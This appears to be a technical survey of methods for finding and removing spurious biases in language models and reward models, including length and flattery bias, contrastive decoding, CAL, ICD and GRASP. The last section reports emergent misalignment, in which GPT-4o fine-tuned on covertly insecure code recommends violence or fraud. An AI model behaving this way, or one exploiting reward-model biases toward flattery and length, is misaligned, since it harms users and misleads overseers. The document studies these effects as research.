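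The evidence on quality is mixed. The main expert's answers had a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary RLHF when humans judged them, counting ties as half a win, and 59.6% when GPT-4 did. But the separate reward model scored the main expert's answers slightly lower on both datasets, as it did for the two other language models in the experiment. That reward model may favour length too, so its scores aren't conclusive. The human comparison used only a limited number of answers.

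### How much the method needs to know about length

Shen and colleagues write that the weak expert captures length without any prior information about it. This is true of the loss, which does not include length and needs no group labels. But they had identified length as the problem before they designed the method, and they needed that knowledge to choose noise that preserves length and to evaluate the method by how much it shortened answers.

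The biased expert's accuracy also casts doubt on whether it learns only length. When Shen's team built the expert from BLOOMZ models of different sizes, its accuracy was 56.4% at 560 million parameters and 66.7% at 7.1 billion. Always choosing the longer answer would score about 58% on rm-static. The smallest expert could therefore be relying on length alone, but the largest must have learned something else as well, possibly part of the task. The main expert was never more than one percentage point more accurate than the biased one.

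Zhao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving their auxiliary model only the number of tokens, which prevents it from learning the task but also from finding any bias other than length. It learns to predict an ordinary reward model's scores from that number. They then train the reward model to keep its preference for good answers while reducing the correlation between its scores and those predictions, alternating between the two models every eight steps. The learned curve rises steadily for short answers and flattens for longer ones, so subtracting a fixed penalty per token would correct some lengths too much and others too little.

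### Structure, jargon and flattery

Reward models favour other surface features besides length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out changes that come from rewriting itself. For 100 questions per feature, three people judged each pair, and the majority vote served as the human preference.

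The four reward models tested chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time on average and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

The training data explains part of this. In 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four models, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A modest imbalance in the data can apparently become a strong preference in the model. But a preference for a surface feature is not always a fault. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did the human judges, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs involving lists.

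To counter such biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues add bias-conflicting examples to the training data. They take a pair of answers in which neither has the feature, have GPT-4o add it to the answer that people rejected, and keep the original preference. For example, if people preferred a plain explanation, the reward model also learns to prefer it to a jargon-filled version of the rejected answer. Fine-tuning on such pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general test of reward models.

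The improvement came mainly from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so training against these features overcorrected.

Someone has to choose the five features in advance. Someone also has to choose the attribute in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which reduces how much a reward model's preference reveals about that attribute. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the choice by measuring which attributes most affect the rewards on a new dataset, then edits the reward model's final layer accordingly. It raised average accuracy on one difficult test from 52.5% to 60.8%, but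 it can select only from a predefined list of attributes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead has a model propose the features.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If length and confidence both raise the reward, a language model that can no longer gain from length may start to sound more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

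Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even for someone who knows each answer's true quality. The trained language model may write answers unlike any in the set. In Shen's results, the ordinary reward model's correlation with length on a fixed set was weakest for Alpaca, at 0.18, yet Alpaca's answers grew the most during RLHF.

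Detecting such a shift requires measuring several features at once in answers written after RLHF. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth's team surveyed comes with enough reported evidence to rule it out. Shen's team measured length after RLHF, but not confidence or flattery.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves both training and the reward model alone. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, start from the observation that small language models repeat themselves and lose the thread more often than large ones. They run a large and a small model side by side and choose tokens that the large model favours more than the small one does. The score of a possible next token $w$ is

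$$s(w) = \log p_{\text{large}}(w) - \log p_{\text{small}}(w)$$

A token can be chosen only if it is plausible, meaning that the large model gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token.

In one of the paper's examples, the large model tends to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" from earlier in the text and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The other probabilities for the first three tokens below are invented, but those for "NetMessage", a meaningless continuation here, come from the paper.

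| Next token | Large model | Small model | Score | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 | yes |
| Honolulu | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 | yes |
| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 | yes |
| NetMessage | 0.000000003 | 0.00000000000008 | 10.6 | no |

The limit here is 0.04, so "1961" is chosen. Without the limit, "NetMessage" would be chosen because the small model assigns it an even lower probability than the large one does.

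O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add a setting $\beta$ for the strength of the subtraction:

$$p(w) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{large}}(w)}{p_{\text{small}}(w)}\right)^{\beta}$$

When $\beta = 0$, this is the large model alone, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the original method. "1961" gets 68% of the probability shared by the three plausible tokens when $\beta = 1$, but 37% when $\beta = 0.5$, where "Hawaii" stays ahead with 42%.

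The ratio in this formula connects the method to the product of experts. If a main model $p$ and a biased model $b$ together fit the data distribution $q$ perfectly, then $q \propto p\,b$, so $p \propto q/b$. Product-of-experts training fits the main model to this ratio. Contrastive decoding computes a similar ratio for every token, with the large model in place of $q$ and the small one in place of $b$. It needs no further training, but both models must run to generate each answer.

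### Language models that score summaries

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the subtraction to counter a bias in how language models grade texts, a task developers often give them. The grades depend on whether a five-point scale runs from 1 to 5 or from 2 to 6, though they should not. On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters mostly answered 4, whereas Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion mostly answered 2.

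Fujinuma subtracted a smaller model from the same family, multiplying its log-probabilities by a weight. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings of how coherent news summaries were, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order:

| Scale | Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B minus 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 8B minus 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.363 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.309 | 0.390 |
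| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.344 | 0.375 |

The subtraction helped Qwen most on the unusual scales and made little difference on the other two. On its own, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to give a usable score for about 98% of the summaries, but its probabilities still contained enough of the family's bias to correct the larger model.

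The method doesn't require a description of the bias, but it needs human ratings to choose the weight and a second setting for each scale. Fujinuma used the summaries of ten articles for this. The chosen weight was often only 0.01 or 0.1, so the small model's preferences had little effect in those cases. For relevance ratings on the scale from 2 to 6, the search selected a weight of 1 for Qwen 7B, and the model's correlation fell from 0.398 to 0.134.

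### When subtraction fails

A small model also makes many correct predictions. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models write as two tokens. After the first token, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99, so subtraction leaves it with a score of almost zero. The plausibility limit prevents a mistake here because no other token qualifies, but it doesn't help when several tokens qualify.

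*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a question whose clues point to bees. Both models favour "bees", but only the larger one gives "invertebrates" a noticeable probability. If the larger model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, and the smaller one gives them 0.50 and 0.001, the log-ratio scores are 0.18 for "bees" and 4.6 for "invertebrates", so the worse answer scores higher.

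Larger auxiliary models make this more likely, as they did in *Learning from others' mistakes*. O'Brien and Lewis raised a 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 51.0% to 56.8% by subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but subtracting a 7-billion-parameter model did harm. Even with the smaller model, accuracy on a factual recall test fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. When Fujinuma replaced the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 7-billion-parameter one, the correlation on the usual scale from 1 to 5 dropped from 0.470 to 0.282.

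Chang and colleagues show that the subtraction works as extrapolation. If a token's raw score changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, subtracting the small model's score predicts the score from a much larger model. With $\beta = 1$, combining models of 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters would approximate a model of about 680 billion. The subtraction should therefore reduce biases that weaken with model size and strengthen those that grow with it.

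Take a story about a nurse in which the large model gives "she" a probability of 0.90 and "he" 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, the result depends on the small model:

| Small model's probability of "she" | Probability of "she" after subtraction |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.97 |

Subtracting a small model helps only if its bias is stronger than the large model's. This fits Fujinuma's results, in which larger Qwen models had a weaker preference for one score. Training the two models on different data creates another risk. Chang and colleagues point out that if the small model mentions one politician much more often than the large one does, the subtraction will favour that politician's rival, whether or not this makes the text more accurate.

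In the middle row, both models have the same bias. The ratio between their probabilities is 1 for both pronouns, so the large model's preference for "she" remains. Comparing the two models would not reveal this bias, although both choose "she" nine times out of ten. Models from the same family are especially likely to share biases because developers usually train them on the same text.

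## Causal-Guided Active Learning: finding biases through a language model's own errors

Comparing a large model with a small one can't reveal a bias they share. Causal-Guided Active Learning (CAL), which Du and colleagues published in 2024, needs only one language model. It searches a dataset for pairs of examples that the model represents almost identically even though their correct answers differ. GPT-4 then describes what the pairs have in common, and CAL adds this description to the prompt as a warning. The model's weights stay the same, so CAL avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to other abilities.

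### Similar states, different answers

When a language model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. CAL uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token in the top layer. Du and colleagues assume that this state mixes the meaning of the text with any spurious features the model has learned to use. Two examples with similar meanings should have the same right answer. If two examples have similar hidden states but different right answers, the similarity must come from something other than meaning, which CAL treats as a bias.

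Formally, examples $i$ and $j$ are a counterexample pair if

$$S(H_i, H_j) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(Y_i, Y_j) < \alpha$$

Here $H$ is the hidden state, $S$ is the cosine similarity, $Y$ is the right answer, and $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are thresholds. $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise, so any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives the same result.

One pair of examples comes from MNLI. In the first, the premise gives a sewing speed of thirteen to sixteen or more inches a second, and the hypothesis is that more than 13 inches a second is possible. The right answer is "entailment". In the second, the premise is "That was Robert Frost" and the hypothesis is "Robert Frost was a poet". The right answer is "neutral", because the premise doesn't mention Frost's profession. Llama-2-13B-chat answered "entailment" both times.

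A pair must also meet three criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The model gets at least one of the two examples right | If it gets both wrong, it may have understood neither |
| Influential | Where the model is wrong, it gives the right answer a probability below a threshold $\tau_p$ | A confident error suggests a strong bias |
| Typical | The model gives the same answer to both examples | A bias that pushes towards one answer is easier to describe |

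If the model gives the same answer to both examples in a pair but the correct answers differ, it must be wrong on at least one. The predictive criterion excludes pairs where it is wrong on both, so every selected pair contains one correct answer and one confident mistake. If the shared feature is a bias, the example the model gets right is bias-aligned and the other is bias-conflicting.

Du and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to get between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs from each dataset, but these pairs contained only 30 to 70 different mistakes, because one mistake can appear in many pairs. For example, 50 mistakes that each match 400 correct answers give 20,000 pairs. CAL therefore finds a dataset's biases from a few dozen errors, far fewer than the 1,000 that Sanh and colleagues sorted by hand.

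### From a pair to a named bias

CAL next extracts what the two hidden states share. If $H_{ik}$ is the number at position $k$ in the hidden state of example $i$, the shared part at that position is

$$b_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{H_{ik}+H_{jk}}{2} & \text{if } \dfrac{|H_{ik}-H_{jk}|}{|H_{ik}+H_{jk}|} < \mu \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Du and colleagues chose the threshold $\mu$ so that about 15% of the positions counted as similar on MNLI. Suppose the hidden states had only four positions and $\mu$ were 0.05. The numbers below are invented:

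| Position | Sewing example | Frost example | Relative difference | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 2.05 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.02 | 2.95 |

The two states have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the last column represents the supposed bias. Real hidden states in this model have 5,120 positions. Distances between points are less informative in so many dimensions, so CAL reduces each pair's shared part to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups pairs that lie close together and leaves out isolated ones.

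The first two directions accounted for over 96% of the variance, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the rest is mostly noise. But the extraction step could create some of this structure. A position with a typical value of 3 contributes about 3 if the two states meet the similarity threshold and 0 if they narrowly miss it. Two such positions could produce up to four clusters, regardless of what the examples have in common.

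GPT-4 names the bias in each cluster. It receives up to 500 pairs in batches of five and writes a sentence for each batch in the form "X is not related to Y", where Y is the goal of the task. Given a second prompt, it reduces these sentences to the three most frequent features. For the pair about sewing and Robert Frost, the bias is word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

Du and colleagues list the names that CAL produced for three datasets:

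| Dataset | Task | Some of the named biases |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Choose the better of two chatbot answers | position, length or complexity, formatting, specific details or a confident tone |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | word overlap, similarity of meaning, speculative language |
| BBQ | Answer questions about people from different social groups | nationality or ethnicity, age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status, cultural association of a name |

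Researchers had already described several of these biases, including those towards longer answers and answers in a certain position. Du and colleagues believe others are new, such as the preference for a confident tone and the effect of words like "perhaps" in an MNLI hypothesis.

BBQ tests for nine types of stereotype, so it gives a rough measure of how many biases CAL can recover. Du and colleagues count seven of the nine as recovered. Three of the seven (gender, sexual orientation and religion) come under one name, "cultural association of a name". Someone who read only that name might not realise that the model stereotypes people by sexual orientation.

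Some of the named features are relevant to the task. A hypothesis that follows from a premise usually resembles it in meaning, and specific details can make an answer better. Speculative words matter too, because "He might build furniture" is a weaker claim than "He builds furniture" and follows from more premises. A model can rely on these features too much, but calling them unrelated to the answer is too strong.

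Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't show which feature is spurious. In CAL, GPT-4 supplies the missing knowledge about the task. For the Chatbot data, it is told to consider every feature except how well the two answers respond to the question, which is the feature the model is supposed to use. GPT-4 is also told that the pairs in a batch share a bias, so it is likely to name one even if they don't.

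### Two ways to warn the model

The simplest way to use a named bias is to add a sentence about it to the prompt. For chatbot answers, the prompt might state that the position and length of the responses are unrelated to their quality. Du and colleagues include only two named biases, both from the largest cluster. Adding more could lower accuracy even when each one helped on its own.

The other prompt contains bias-conflicting examples with their correct answers. One could be the Robert Frost example with the answer "neutral", which shows that shared words don't guarantee entailment. The prompt also includes an instruction not to use biased information, but it doesn't have to identify the bias.

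Du and colleagues tested both prompts on Llama-2 and on Vicuna-13B, another chat model of the same size. They found biases in Chatbot and tested the prompts on Chatbot and MT-Bench, a second set of paired chatbot answers. They likewise used biases from MNLI for tests on MNLI and HANS. BBQ and UNQOVER measure social stereotypes. The scores are accuracy, except on Chatbot and MT-Bench, where they show how often the model agreed with the majority of human judges:

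| Model and prompt | Chatbot | MT-Bench | MNLI | HANS | BBQ | UNQOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain | 38.9% | 34.5% | 65.9% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 23.4% |
| Llama-2, bias known to researchers | 42.7% | 41.2% | 67.2% | 55.0% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama-2, bias named by CAL | 40.5% | 43.3% | 67.4% | 55.5% | 51.5% | 60.3% |
| Llama-2, ordinary examples | 40.4% | 46.9% | 66.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% | 23.1% |
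| Llama-2, CAL's counterexamples | 41.6% | 49.8% | 64.1% | 59.3% | 53.5% | 32.3% |
| Vicuna, plain | 35.2% | 43.8% | 66.7% | 38.3% | 47.9% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, bias known to researchers | 38.2% | 50.0% | 69.6% | 55.0% | 49.5% | 35.2% |
| Vicuna, bias named by CAL | 39.9% | 50.0% | 69.8% | 57.1% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| Vicuna, ordinary examples | 37.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 62.5% | 59.7% | 48.9% |
| Vicuna, CAL's counterexamples | 39.8% | 49.4% | 69.5% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 58.5% |

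Naming the bias improved on the plain prompt in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point. It did about as well as methods designed for known biases.

Counterexamples raised accuracy on HANS more than ordinary examples did, but lowered it on MNLI. Llama-2 rose from 53.1% with ordinary examples to 59.3% with counterexamples on HANS, but fell from 66.1% to 64.1% on MNLI. Vicuna gained 1.2 points on HANS and lost 1.5 on MNLI. Most of Vicuna's improvement over the plain prompt on HANS came from having any examples, since ordinary ones had already raised its accuracy from 38.3% to 62.5%.

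The improvement on HANS also depended on the type of overlap. With counterexamples, Llama-2's accuracy rose from 63.6% to 74.0% where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, and from 47.0% to 54.8% where it repeats a continuous stretch of the premise. Accuracy stayed near chance, at 49.2%, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

These gains start from low scores. After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT, which is more than a hundred times smaller, did about as well on HANS as these models did with counterexamples, and far better on MNLI. CAL's prompts may reduce a chat model's reliance on word overlap, but they don't make up for the lack of training on the task.

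Llama-2's large gain on UNQOVER has little to do with the biases CAL found. UNQOVER's questions don't contain enough information to answer them. For the two stereotype datasets, Du and colleagues replaced their usual warning with an instruction from earlier research to choose the "unknown" option when the model lacks information. Llama-2 scored 60.3% on UNQOVER with this instruction, compared with 26.3% with the usual warning, which was only a few points above the plain prompt.

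The steps that find and name the biases were less sensitive to the set-up. When Du and colleagues used a fifth of the MNLI data, Llama-2's scores changed by less than half a point. When they replaced GPT-4 with an open model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, to name the biases, the scores on the first five tests stayed almost the same, though the score on UNQOVER fell to 51.0%.

### Does a shared state reveal a bias?

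The model chooses its next token using the top-layer hidden state of the last token. If it is about to answer "entailment" to two questions, the two hidden states may be similar for that reason alone. Requiring similar states may therefore add little to requiring the same answer. CAL could then pair a correct "entailment" with almost any confident but wrong one, whatever caused the mistake.

Robert Frost really was a poet, and Llama-2 may have relied on that fact when it answered "entailment". Telling it to ignore word overlap would not correct that mistake. For this task, it would need an instruction to use only the information in the premise.

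Other pairs seem to show only that a question is hard. In one, the premise says that some things "would just snap" and the hypothesis says that they would break "under that much force". Llama-2 answered "entailment", but the label is "neutral", presumably because the premise doesn't mention how much force there was. This example is from a pair that Du and colleagues describe as an outlier, in which they could hardly find a meaningful bias. Clustering can remove isolated cases like this one, but not a kind of difficulty common enough to form its own cluster, such as hypotheses that add a plausible detail.

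The labels can be biased too. In one Chatbot pair, the model and the human judges both preferred a long answer that gave the wrong city for where the band Nirvana formed over a short, correct one. CAL counts this as a success because the model agreed with the judges, although both may have favoured the long answer for its length.

The argument is strongest for position bias. One pair contains the same two answers about antitrust law in opposite orders, and the model chose whichever came first. The difficulty of the question can't explain this, because only the order changed. Most pairs lack this control because their examples differ in many ways at once.

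Du and colleagues also report that Llama-2 did better when told to ignore the newly named biases. This suggests that the warnings are useful, but the improvement could come partly from any instruction to judge more carefully. The CAL paper doesn't test this by including a warning about an arbitrary feature for comparison. Vitry and colleagues ran a similar control when they removed random concepts from an image classifier.

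### Exact answers and hidden states

CAL requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Two requests for a story about a nurse's day might have nearly identical hidden states, but their example stories in the training data would almost certainly differ. CAL would then treat the requests as a counterexample pair even though no bias is involved.

The search also needs the model's hidden states and the probability it gives the right answer, which outside researchers can't get from closed models such as GPT-4. Du and colleagues tried to get around this by giving GPT-4 the warnings they had derived from Llama-2. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 82.4% on MNLI, from 65.1% to 67.8% on HANS and from 88.9% to 98.7% on UNQOVER, but fell from 90.7% to 87.0% on BBQ.

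The warnings can therefore help a model other than the one they came from, though this doesn't show that CAL can find biases specific to GPT-4. The loss on BBQ may come from the advice to choose "unknown". That answer is always right on UNQOVER, but it is wrong for about half of BBQ's questions, which contain enough information to answer them.

### An independent test on six models

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, tested CAL on six chat models as a comparison for their own method. The table gives results without examples in the prompt. The bias score measures how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes when a BBQ question contains too little information, and zero means no lean:

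| Model | BBQ, plain | BBQ, CAL | Bias score, plain | Bias score, CAL | UNQOVER, plain | UNQOVER, CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32.2% | 41.4% | 2.44 | 0.87 | 7.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 48.6% | 51.3% | 5.86 | 1.41 | 34.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 71.0% | 55.5% | 13.62 | 0.08 | 20.8% | 99.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 33.5% | 6.78 | −0.01 | 16.2% | 33.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.7% | 48.0% | 4.97 | 0.72 | 41.4% | 35.3% |
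| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 68.3% | 10.30 | 2.28 | 33.1% | 67.5% |

The bias score fell for every model, but accuracy on BBQ fell for three of the six. Llama-3's results are consistent with a model that nearly always answers "unknown", which would get UNQOVER almost entirely right and score about 50% on BBQ. Vicuna 7B scored about a third on BBQ, with a bias score close to zero, as it would if it always picked the same letter from three options. A low bias score can therefore mean that the model has stopped using the question.

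The two papers report similar BBQ scores for Vicuna 13B with CAL but different scores without it. Du and colleagues measured an improvement from 47.9% to 48.5%, while Li and colleagues measured a drop from 63.7% to 48.0%. The difference probably comes from the plain prompts they used as baselines. With examples in the prompt, Du's team measured a gain of 5.8 points for this model, while Li's team measured a loss of one point. Across all six models, counterexamples improved BBQ accuracy only for Llama-2 13B and Mistral.

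FairSteer changes a model's hidden states while the model generates an answer. It scored higher than CAL on BBQ in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but it had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained its classifier, which detects biased hidden states, partly on BBQ. They left CAL out of the free-text tests mainly because those tests lack a clear set of possible answers.

### Newer models and several biases at once

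In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had helped develop CAL, tested whether GPT-5.1 still relied on similarity of meaning, one of the biases CAL had named on MNLI. They selected 3,000 MNLI examples in which the premise and hypothesis were very similar and 3,000 in which they were not. In both sets, each of the three labels was correct for one third of the examples, but GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of the similar pairs and 24.7% of the dissimilar ones.

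This suggests that the bias persists in a much stronger model. Some of the gap could also come from doubtful labels, since a hypothesis almost identical to its premise but labelled "neutral" may be mislabelled.

Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark in which five features all push a model towards "entailment": high word overlap, similar meaning, a short hypothesis, a speculative word, and a man in a typically male occupation. They compared CAL with batch calibration, which corrects a model's answer probabilities using their average over many questions and doesn't identify any bias. The table gives accuracy without examples in the prompt:

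| Model | HANS, plain | HANS, CAL | Five biases, plain | Five biases, CAL | Five biases, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 76.2% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 54.8% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 74.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 65.6% | 34.2% | 38.4% | 41.9% |

CAL helped in every case, but its gains on HANS were two points or less. With five biases at once, even the largest of the three models stayed below 55% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. One reason may be that CAL's original prompt warns against only two features. For Llama, calibration worked better than CAL, perhaps because it corrects a general tendency to answer "entailment", whatever the cause.

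Letting models reason before answering made little difference on this benchmark. GPT-5.1 rose from 55.8% to 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 61.1% to 63.4%. But when each question contained only three of the features, reasoning raised GPT-5.1 from 70.7% to 87.9%.

The benchmark's "neutral" examples may explain part of the difficulty. If a premise describes Alex, a constable, without mentioning Alex's gender, a hypothesis about what "he" did counts as neutral because Alex could be a woman. Many readers would assume that "he" refers to Alex and answer "entailment". A model that interprets pronouns this way would be marked wrong even if it had no stereotype about constables.

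Biases can also offset each other. Sun and colleagues selected examples from SNLI in which similar meaning pushes towards "entailment" while low word overlap pushes towards "neutral". Gemma scored 74.3% on these, compared with 73.6% and 71.5% on examples with only one of the two features. Warning a model about only one of two opposing biases might therefore make the other more influential, though this experiment didn't test that.

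### Rewriting the data with ICD

A warning in the prompt leaves the bias in both the training data and the model. ICD, a 2025 successor to CAL, corrects the training data instead. It first fine-tunes a language model on an instruction dataset so that the model learns the dataset's biases, then runs CAL on that model. Next, it has a language model rewrite examples until the features CAL named no longer help to predict the answers. Finally, it trains the main model by ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten data.

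ICD measures how much a feature $B$ helps by its information gain, the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(Y;B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. The word "not" appears in 200 reviews, of which 160 are negative and 40 positive. The other 800 consist of 340 negative and 460 positive reviews. Without knowing whether a review contains "not", the uncertainty is 1 bit. It is 0.722 bits for reviews with the word and 0.984 for those without, so the average is

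$$H(Y \mid B) = 0.2 \times 0.722 + 0.8 \times 0.984 \approx 0.931$$

The information gain is therefore about 0.069 bits. To reduce it, a language model can add "not" to positive reviews without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "The room was clean" with "The room was not dirty":

| Positive reviews rewritten | With "not": negative | With "not": positive | Without "not": negative | Without "not": positive | Information gain |
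|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 340 | 460 | 0.069 bits |
| 60 | 160 | 100 | 340 | 400 | 0.014 bits |
| 120 | 160 | 160 | 340 | 340 | 0 bits |
| 160 | 160 | 200 | 340 | 300 | 0.005 bits |

After 120 rewrites, half of the reviews in each group are positive, and the word alone doesn't help predict the answer. Further rewriting creates a bias in the opposite direction. Unlike the weights in LfF or JTT, this correction doesn't reduce the influence of any example.

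Rewriting can also introduce a new spurious feature. If the language model used the same phrase in all 120 rewritten reviews and nowhere else, that phrase would appear only in positive reviews. Its information gain would be 0.132 bits, almost twice that of "not" in the original data. Checking that "not" has an information gain of zero wouldn't reveal this problem. Rewriting some negative reviews in the same style would make it less likely.

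The criterion also cannot identify which features are spurious, because a feature that a model should use, such as whether the reviewer liked the product, has the highest information gain. ICD therefore depends on CAL to identify the right features. If CAL identified similarity of meaning as a bias in inference data, removing its information gain would also remove evidence relevant to the task.

ICD's developers tested it on SNLI, HANS, PAWS, MNLI and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. They concluded that rewriting the data helped the model generalise across tasks. But they had to leave out LIMA, a dataset of open-ended requests and answers.

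Information gain is of little use for such data, because nearly every answer is unique. If 400 open requests each have a different answer, the uncertainty about which answer belongs to a request is $\log_2 400$, or 8.64 bits. Knowing whether a request contains a feature found in exactly half of them reduces this to $\log_2 200$, or 7.64 bits. The information gain is therefore 1 bit whether the feature is the topic of the request or a stray comma. Rewriting cannot bring it to zero as long as half of the requests contain the feature and every answer is different.

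## GRASP: locating a bias in the weights of an ordinary fine-tune

CAL needs questions with exact answers, which rules out data such as stories and most advice. GRASP looks for the bias in a model's weights instead. It fine-tunes a language model in the ordinary way and treats the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix as the bias. It then discards that model and fine-tunes the original again while blocking changes along those directions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method mainly on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

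### Insecure code and the intent behind it

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For example, it recommended violence or fraud when asked how to make money fast.

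In two control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure answers when the users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to make a model misaligned.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as a dataset bias. The code came from a language model instructed to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious actor would. Every training example therefore combines a task, writing insecure code, with a spurious feature, malicious intent. Outside this dataset, people also write insecure code for other reasons, such as teaching. The educational version keeps the task and changes the intent.

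To explain why the intent spreads to other topics, they describe a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as an average over the personas $p$ it could adopt:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

A pretrained model adopts a persona that suits the prompt, such as a teacher for a child's question. Because every training example has the same malicious author, fine-tuning makes that author's persona more likely on every prompt. Suppose the malicious persona gives a harmful answer to some question half the time and the other personas never do. If fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's probability from 0.1% to 20%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 10%.

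None of the examples conflicts with this bias, so LfF and JTT would have nothing useful to upweight. The bias causes harm only outside the training task.

How often the effect appears depends on the questions and the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training on 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both of the model's runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

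### What a weight update contains

A language model does much of its computation by multiplying a list of numbers $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, it adds $\Delta W a$ to the output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources, keeps $W$ fixed and learns $\Delta W$ as the product of two thin matrices. A 5,000 × 5,000 matrix has 25 million entries. At rank 32, the two thin matrices have 320,000 in total, and $\Delta W$ can respond to at most 32 independent patterns in its input.

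Singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into such patterns, ordered by strength:

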